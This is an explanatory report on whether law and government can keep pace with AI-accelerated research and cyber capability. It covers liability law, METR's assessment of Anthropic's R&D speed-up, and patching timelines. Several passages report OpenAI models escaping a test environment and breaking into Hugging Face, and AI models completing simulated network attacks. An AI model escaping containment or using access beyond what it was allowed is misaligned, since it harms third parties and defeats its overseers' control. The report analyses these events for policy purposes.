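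Narayanan doubts that people will drop out of the process so easily. Commenting in September 2026 on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI leads, he pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, leaving people the essential but hard-to-formalize work between tasks. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated AI research may not lead quickly to AI that is superhuman at everything, because a system has to encounter real problems to become good at solving them, and that takes time.

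If people keep doing the work between tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor's view can hold even with a great deal of automation inside AI companies. A closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, would threaten their view. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, and Narayanan would regulate such a loop directly rather than limit computing power.

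Even a closed loop would leave factories, trials and laws as slow as before. The view would fail only if the loop's owner could also use the results without waiting for the rest of society, for instance to break into other countries' computer systems or to equip an army. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. But a government would not need public adoption to use such a system in secret, and other governments might first learn of the capability when it was used against them.

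## The case that governments can respond in time without hurrying

Even if AI speeds up research and the results spread quickly, governments may not have to legislate faster. Much existing law applies to new inventions without amendment, and officials can use some powers without waiting for a new law. Some lawyers and politicians add that a hurried law can do more damage than a late one.

### Law that already applies

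Existing rules often settle questions about a new technology without controversy, as Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, points out in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). She recalls a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. She also doubts the metaphor, common in writing on law and technology, of a race that law is bound to lose. In her view, it treats law and technology as if one could measure the progress of both.

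Bennett Moses identifies four kinds of legal problem that new technology does cause:

- Lawmakers may need a special rule, as they did for road traffic.
- An old rule may become unclear. Once in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child, a rule giving custody to the "mother" no longer settled who that was.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. The US ban on disability discrimination protected people who were already impaired, but perhaps not healthy people whose genes put them at risk.
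- A rule may lose its purpose. Some American states let farmers claim for damage by wandering cattle only if they had fenced their land. This kept the range open until barbed wire made fencing cheap.

Even if such problems are rare, faster research could produce more of them. If one capability in 50 exposes a gap, twice as many capabilities will expose twice as many gaps.

Courts have already allowed product liability claims over software faults that nobody could pinpoint. After a series of Toyota cars accelerated by themselves, the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the responsible bug with certainty, but in 2013 a federal court in California let the litigation continue. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites the case to show the value of *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that requires the defendant to show it took care if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens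 only through carelessness. The leading case, from 1863, concerns a pedestrian hit by a falling barrel. Dickinson thinks the doctrine could also help people injured by AI systems whose inner workings nobody can explain. He argues similarly that defamation law could apply to chatbots that spread falsehoods about people, because it requires a publisher at fault but not a human author.

Computer-misuse law has worked less well. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes unauthorised access a crime, but it rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says the company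 would be liable if an OpenAI employee had done the same thing. By 13 October, prosecutors had filed no charges, and two senators had introduced a bill to extend the act to operators of AI agents (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

Lawyers disagree about how large this gap is. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), one provision of the act requires only recklessness, and victims can sue for damages. A company that deliberately disabled safeguards while leaving a model connected to outside networks might therefore be liable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He thinks prosecutors would have to show that the company was substantially certain a crime would occur and went ahead anyway.

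California had closed part of the gap before the July breach. A state rule in force since 1 January 2026 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) recounts how a legal nonprofit relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI over the breach in late September. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", and the nonprofit still has to prove the rest of its case. But to have the rule ready in time, California's legislators only had to expect that some company would one day blame its AI, and did not need to foresee what OpenAI's models would do.

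Not every law can be that general. In Bennett Moses's example of car safety, a law that requires anti-lock brakes excludes better brakes that work differently. Setting a stopping distance instead would allow those brakes, but would still exclude an imaginary car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off what it hits. A law that covered every possibility, such as "All must act so as to preserve human life", would give manufacturers no useful guidance. So she proposes that legislatures set goals and leave the details to expert agencies, which can update rules faster. US agencies have less freedom to do this than when she wrote, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

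Courts can also be very slow to adapt a statute. In 1996 Congress extended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to almost any machine connected to the internet. On one plausible reading, an employee who checked private email on an office computer then committed a federal offence if company policy forbade it. Lower courts disagreed about that reading for decades, and the Supreme Court rejected it only in 2021. Dickinson takes this as a warning against writing laws for particular technologies, but it also shows that judges can take 25 years to fix an outdated law.

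A more serious objection is that general law mostly acts after harm. Calo expects OpenAI to benefit from the lack of precedent if anybody sues it, whereas later defendants will struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen such a breach. Negligence law becomes clearer partly because people get hurt. The fear of paying damages can make companies careful beforehand, but no company can pay more than it owns, so this fear is a weak safeguard against a catastrophe. Holding a company liable also requires somebody to sue. The head of Hugging Face wanted AI companies held accountable but said his company would not take legal action for now.

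### Powers that governments already hold

Governments can do a good deal without passing a new law. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, and declaring an emergency can let officials use powers that the legislature granted long before. A government can restrict foreign sales of chips or software by changing its export control regulations, and it can set conditions for any company that wants to sell to it. These powers shorten the decision lag, because the legislature or the constitution has already settled who may act. They do little to shorten the recognition lag, because officials can't restrict a capability they don't know about.

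A Pentagon directive of January 2026 sets a fast pace for procurement by requiring the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Lorna Enow, a master's student at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, discusses the directive in *The 30-Day problem*, an essay on the school's website. She rejects the idea that countries must choose between speed and democracy, and proposes that elected representatives set broad limits and that standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. Regulations would specify the results an AI system must achieve and leave developers to decide how to build it.

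This could plausibly save time while keeping democratic checks, but Enow does not estimate how much. And the 30-day rule is about how fast a government can adopt AI, which is a different problem from controlling it. She presents the EU's AI Act as another way to save time, because it lets lower-risk systems go ahead once they meet basic standards. Delegation makes later decisions faster, but setting it up takes ordinary legislation, and the Act was slow to pass.

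Standing powers also help only if the people who hold them want to use them. In September 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create AI models to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). If the FBI follows that policy, it will not investigate accidents like the Hugging Face breach, even where the law allows it to. President Trump wrote the same month that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a strong and smart president. His government introduced a security review for advanced models in August, but it was voluntary.

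A president can even use these powers to prevent regulation. In late 2025, Trump moved to stop states from making their own AI rules. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed European experts, who thought the durability of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details. If they are right, an executive unwilling to implement or enforce a law can weaken it even if it is well designed.

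### The costs of haste

In mid-September 2026, the House of Representatives had four legislative days left before its members left to campaign for the midterms. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, but House Speaker Mike Johnson, also a Republican, opposed it. He told CNN on 13 September that if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He said regulation has "got to be done right", as reported in Phifer's (2026) *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*.

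Johnson's warning about China is mainly an argument against strict rules. A law that held American developers back would do so whether Congress wrote it in a week or in two years. Haste matters to that argument only if it makes Congress more likely to impose burdens that do nothing for safety.

Dickinson gives examples of such burdens from the early regulation of lifts. New York barred women from operating them before seven in the morning. Minnesota required operators to have licences, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, a rule that Dickinson thinks pleased the operators' union. These were poor laws, but lawmakers had not rushed them. A New York shop installed the first passenger lift in 1857, and Minnesota did not pass its law until 1901, nor New York until 1919. The laws are better evidence against detailed rules for one technology than against quick legislation.

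The arguments about capture and scrutiny apply more directly to haste. Large companies have strong reasons to influence regulation, while its costs are spread thinly among the public, so Dickinson expects the biggest technology firms to shape the rules meant to restrain them. A legislature in a hurry would probably depend on them even more, because they have the technical knowledge and other groups would have little time to respond. On scrutiny, Enow points to China's Covid-tracking apps, whose false positives trapped millions of people in lockdowns. She argues that the errors compounded because there were no effective ways to challenge or review the results.

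Some people who oppose haste still want regulation. In March, Johnson called for a single national framework that would protect children and avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. Enow also wants regulation, made by faster institutions. By contrast, Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, told AI companies to "go ahead" and regulate themselves, as quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Dickinson is closer to Sacks on new legislation because he thinks it should be rare, but he wants courts to apply existing law to AI companies as they would to anyone else.

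In the short run, though, wanting more time can have the same effect as wanting no law. No AI bill in the House looked close to passing before the campaign break. A politician who names a measure and a date for voting on it gives some evidence of wanting time to improve the law.

Waiting can be dangerous if the harm is permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that without a new law there is a 1% chance each month of an irreversible disaster, and that a careful law would remove the risk but take 24 months. The chance of disaster before it takes effect is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%. A hurried law that takes six months and only halves the monthly risk would lower the chance over the same 24 months to about 14%.

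If nobody improved the hurried law, its total risk would reach the careful law's 21% after about three and a half years. So the case for acting quickly depends on whether the legislature can correct its mistakes. Waiting would be better if Congress left a bad AI law in place for decades, or if the hurried law did nothing to reduce the risk. Waiting is also easier to defend when a government can repair or compensate for the harm.

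### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between the three positions comes down to four factual questions:

- **How large is the speed-up?** The compression factor could stay near 2 or rise to 10 or more.
- **Does the speed-up leave the laboratory?** The answer may differ between a new drug and a new hacking tool.
- **How long do governments take?** A statute, a court ruling and an executive order can have very different response lags.
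- **Can anyone change either pace?** Governments might prepare measures in advance, and AI developers might slow down voluntarily or under compulsion.

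## How much AI has sped up software engineering and AI research

The best measurement of the speed-up so far covers only one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

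Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on its computing power, headcount, amount of code, and spending on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps). METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld a few items entirely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could see.

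### Two years of progress in one

METR's main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI built to compare models that have taken different tests. Epoch gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and predicts the model's score on the test as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all these numbers to the known results at once, which puts a new model that takes only hard tests on the same scale as an old one that could manage only easy tests.

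When METR plotted Anthropic's models on this scale by date, the line rose 1.9 times as steeply after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With other choices of method, tests and models, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that almost all of them were near 2.

METR's overall judgment is less precise than the index figure. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that somebody can check.

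The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher number to the newer internal models that METR included. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that, based on the released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A government that watched only the public products could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

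The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection after seeing METR's data. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he gets a factor of about 1.4. In the example above, if five of the year's 19 points came from the larger run, 14 would remain to compare with the earlier 10. This matters for forecasts because the gain will not recur next year unless Anthropic makes a similar leap in the size of its training runs. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

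METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, its trend line would steepen even if the best models in the world were not improving any faster. In that case, the lower figure may be more useful to a government that wants to know how quickly the most dangerous capabilities are advancing.

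### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power each year, but it also did so before October 2025. Growth in computing power could explain an acceleration only if that growth had sped up, and METR is confident that it did not for training. This does not fully answer Ord's objection, since steady growth over several years can still come all at once, in one very large training run. It also does not rule out the objection Dean Ball reported about Anthropic's spending on computing power, because that spending also covers running experiments, serving customers and operating the company's own AI agents.

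METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and warns that this number is very uncertain. It is more confident that AI accounts for a majority. If these are shares of the extra speed, and AI were the only thing that had changed, the factor would be 1.8 rather than 2. The range is wide once the uncertainty about the total comes in:

| Total speed-up | AI alone, if it caused half of the increase | AI alone, if it caused 80% |
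|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Little of the evidence for the 80% is public. Anthropic's researchers describe large gains in their own areas, and one said colleagues had found some very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time to see which worked. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it has lasted. However, METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens the evidence from timing.

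METR also looked for limits that might stop further progress within 12 months. It saw no sign of a significant limit in new algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But METR changed its view several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it has little confidence in its conclusion. The finding therefore doesn't show that AI research has no bottlenecks, but it does suggest that anyone who expects one to slow Anthropic down in 2027 should be able to name it.

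Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

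That is a reasonable worry, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment, as METR itself complains. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to fit it together. In the one attempt at an outside check, the economist Karthik Tadepalli went through public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he came away convinced by it.

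### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Whether the factor is slightly below or above 2 matters at Anthropic, which set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's risk report with the private one, in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speedup was above 2x. METR calculated from figures in the private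 version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x.

METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. It also found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

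METR had criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February, more severely. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence showed that the model could not automate research. Its strongest criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By October, METR thought this was probably happening.

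McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. The company disclosed part of this in a filing for its stock-market launch. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic now says it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and is considering the implications.

Anthropic's public position therefore changed from "not yet" to "crossed" within a few months, while an outside group was reading its private data. In August, a government had only the public report and would have thought there was more time than Anthropic's own figures suggested. Governments could not have shortened this part of the recognition lag by working faster, because the company held the information.

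### How companies rate their own research

Both Anthropic and OpenAI also publish measures of how much research their AI systems do. These are easy to mistake for measures of speed.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. By August 2026, Claude worked at this level on 26% of the AI research and development that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

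Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If the models overrated AI's contribution, the total would be too high, and if later models gave higher ratings than earlier ones for the same work, the index would rise even though nothing else had changed. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to have AI judge AI's work, and that there is no standard method that would let other developers publish comparable figures.

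Even if the ratings are right, 26% is not enough to explain a doubling. If the figure is a share of working time, Claude does this work instantly, and everything else goes on at the old speed, the bottleneck formula gives research that is only 1.35 times as fast. If progress has doubled because of AI, most of the gain must come from the larger body of work in which Claude assists, as Anthropic's staff also told METR. If the index rose to 50% or 60%, the work that Claude leads could double the speed of research by itself.

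In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its milestone of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. OpenAI relied on its own measurements to decide that it had reached the milestone, and no outside group has done at OpenAI what METR did at Anthropic. The definition also doesn't specify how much sooner a project finishes, and a laboratory with many capable automated interns may still have to wait for its senior researchers to decide what the interns should do.

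Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before it had coding agents. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, argues that an eightfold rise in code still implies a large effect. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, he calculates, standard economic models all predict that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. A simple model shows how eight times as much code might only double output. In this model, output depends on code, which contributes a share *s*, and on everything else, so eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^*s*. That is a doubling if *s* is a third, and about a 1.5-fold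 rise if *s* is a fifth.

Kwa's assumption about quality is the weak point. AI often writes longer code than a person would, and it makes code easy enough to write for trivial purposes. If half of the extra code were worthless, the real increase would be about fourfold, and a share of a third would give a factor of 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

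### Software work outside the AI companies

Ordinary programmers have no access to Anthropic's internal models and much less computing power for running agents, but their output has still grown substantially. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that they were submitting pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of a program, so it is closer to finished work than a line of code is.

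The gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release now takes about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the programs, which a count of releases would miss. But downloads did not rise to match, so there is little sign that users benefited much more.

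In a well-known experiment, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% more productive, as Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. In the spring of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects (whose code anyone can read and improve), had them list 246 tasks from their own work, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

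The slowdown finding is now out of date, as it concerned early-2025 tools and people who knew their projects extremely well. By its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had new data and was writing about how AI speeds up developers. The gap between how fast people felt they worked and their measured speed is still relevant, because some of the most striking claims about AI research today come from surveys.

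### Where agents still fall short

Pull requests address problems that someone has already defined. Research also requires choosing the question, noticing when a result is wrong and judging whether it matters, and AI does this less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both.

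Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, an author may judge a rival attempt at the same question harshly, and models have improved since. But the division between engineering and judgment fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that AI speeds up research there mainly by helping people. They also described early signs of Claude making larger contributions on its own in several parts of the training process, and METR expects such contributions to become more important soon.

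Until it does, a closed feedback loop is unlikely. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining, which agrees with Naam's estimate that they are too weak. A doubling in researchers' productivity is consistent with this, because if better tools produce that doubling and then stop improving, progress continues at twice the old speed without accelerating further.

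METR's index does not yet show whether the change was a one-off doubling or part of a self-sustaining loop. It has about a year of data since the change, from a small number of models, and a straight line that steepens in October 2025 fits the data about as well as a gentle curve. METR did see hints that some growth rates had risen again recently, and it considers further acceleration a significant risk.

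### How a twelvefold gain shrinks to 30%

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR calls the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains in productivity don't necessarily produce equal gains for the company. The twelvefold estimate can still be sincere and roughly accurate for some kind of productivity while Anthropic's progress has only doubled and ordinary software releases have risen by 30%.

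Misjudgment explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated their productivity with AI by a factor of about 1.4 (1.2 × 1.19). If Anthropic's staff did the same, their estimated 12-fold gain would really be an 8.4-fold gain.

Estimates of the time AI saves are hard to interpret because AI also changes what work people choose to do. An engineer who asks Claude for ten versions of an experiment may get work done that would have taken two weeks by hand. Without AI, though, she would have tried only the two most promising versions. She has produced all ten in a fraction of that time, but the other eight may have added very little.

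When people estimate how much AI speeds up their work, they also tend to think of the tasks it does well. If AI makes 55% of a job 12 times faster and doesn't change the rest, the whole job goes twice as fast. If it speeds up only 25% of the job that much, the whole job goes 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the job, such as meetings, reviewing code, waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next, takes up more of the day as everything else gets faster.

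Individual productivity gains shrink further at the level of the company. Researchers who each run ten times as many experiments compete for the same computing power, and some will make the same discovery. Outside the AI companies, someone has to test the additional code, fit it into a product and persuade customers to use it, and neither the number of customers nor their working hours have risen 12-fold.

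The three figures come from different people using different tools, so they aren't successive stages of one process. A software firm with Anthropic's internal models might increase its product releases by far more than 30%, but it would still run into most of the same losses.

### Which factor fits which work

For AI research at Anthropic, the evidence supports a compression factor of about 2 on tasks with checkable answers, though anything from 1.3 to 3 would be consistent with what METR observed. For the best models across the industry, 1.4 is a safer estimate until someone examines another developer as closely. With AI, programmers elsewhere produce two to three times as much code but only about 1.3 times as many finished products. Nobody has measured a compression factor for open-ended research, where choosing the problem is a large part of the work.

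In the two years it takes to pass a law, a 1.4-fold speedup would produce nearly three years of progress at the old rate, and a 3-fold speedup would produce six. METR's data cannot yet rule out either speedup.

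## Cybersecurity: finding flaws faster than they are repaired

A program that finds software flaws needs no factory or clinical trial, so its strategic timeline can be almost as short as its research timeline. Repairing the flaws involves many more people and takes much longer than finding them.

### From discovery to installation

A software flaw normally goes through four steps before it stops being dangerous. Someone discovers it and discloses it, usually in private, to the software's maintainers. They write and release a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. By convention, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the finder publishes details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

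Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists. Once a patch is released, attackers can study what it changed and target anyone who has not yet installed it.

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws more than any other step, though it can also draft patches. People still do much of the work of confirming that a reported flaw is real, judging how serious it is and checking that the patch breaks nothing else. The owner then has to install the patch, and a hospital or power company may have to wait for a maintenance window because it can't switch a system off at will. If a manufacturer has stopped supporting an old machine, there may be no patch to install. Routers and similar network devices are a particular problem because, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* points out, many of them cannot run ordinary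 security monitoring, so their owners may not notice a break-in.

### How quickly the models improve

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks much as METR does for software, but at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

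AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a second network that no earlier model had completed. GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts. Because the gain on the second network came from an update to a model AISI had already tested, testing each model once is not enough to keep a government informed.

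The simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI says its results do not show how well the models would do against defended systems, although OpenAI's models did break into a real company, Hugging Face, in July. The time horizons are also uncertain. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings of people doing them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure its limit. AISI also allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do, since they gain most from a larger allowance.

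OpenAI's risk classifications rose just as quickly. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, a first for one of its launches, and described this as a precaution. On 1 September, just under seven months later, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the top level. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach "Critical" by finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Both classifications are OpenAI's own judgments, and because the first was precautionary, the interval is only a rough measure of how fast the capability grew.

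### How quickly attackers strike

Google's threat researchers track the time to exploit, the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security. By 2024 it had fallen to −1 day, and the estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

A few very early attacks can make the average negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the average is also −7 days. The number of zero-days has not risen much either. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

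AI can't have caused most of this decline, which was well under way before models could do serious security work. In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful break-ins still came from human and organisational failures. The first zero-day attack tool that Google believes criminals developed with AI appeared in May 2026. Google stopped the operation before the criminals could use the tool, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

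Newer figures are mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. The median time from publication of a flaw's CVE record (its entry in the standard public catalogue) to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, much the same as in earlier years, although the number of new CVE records had grown by 45% in six months.

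Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. This is evidence against the fear that a surge in flaws found by AI would immediately lead to many more attacks. But CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that the big AI bug-finding programmes started only in April and May, and that attacks often come to light months after a flaw does.

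### How quickly owners install patches

Verizon's annual report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. These organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38%.

Defenders may well have been working harder. The median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, supplied more than a billion patching records for the analysis.

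Exploiting a flaw was the most common way into an organisation, ahead of stolen passwords and other credentials, for the first time in the nearly 20 years of Verizon's report. Its researchers blame slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). All these figures are from 2025, so owners were already patching more slowly before Mythos Preview began finding flaws.

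The public CVE catalogue of security flaws is growing quickly too. It gained 93,450 records between 1 January and 9 November 2026, about 300 a day. Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database, who add severity ratings and other details to these records, already had a large backlog in 2024, when records were arriving at less than half that rate.

### The three-day deadline

On 10 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI might leave defenders even less time between a patch and an attack. The order also followed priorities in an executive order on AI that President Trump signed the week before.

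The deadline depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether anyone on the internet can reach the affected system, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether the attack would give the attacker complete control. The full table in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* shows that any three of these conditions are enough for the three-day limit, so an agency can have three days to repair a flaw that nobody has yet attacked. Most other cases get 14 or 60 days, and the least urgent can wait for the next major upgrade.

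CISA hopes to free staff for urgent repairs by letting agencies postpone most of the rest. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws had to be repaired within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

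Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new limits. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. It is therefore too early to know whether the order works.
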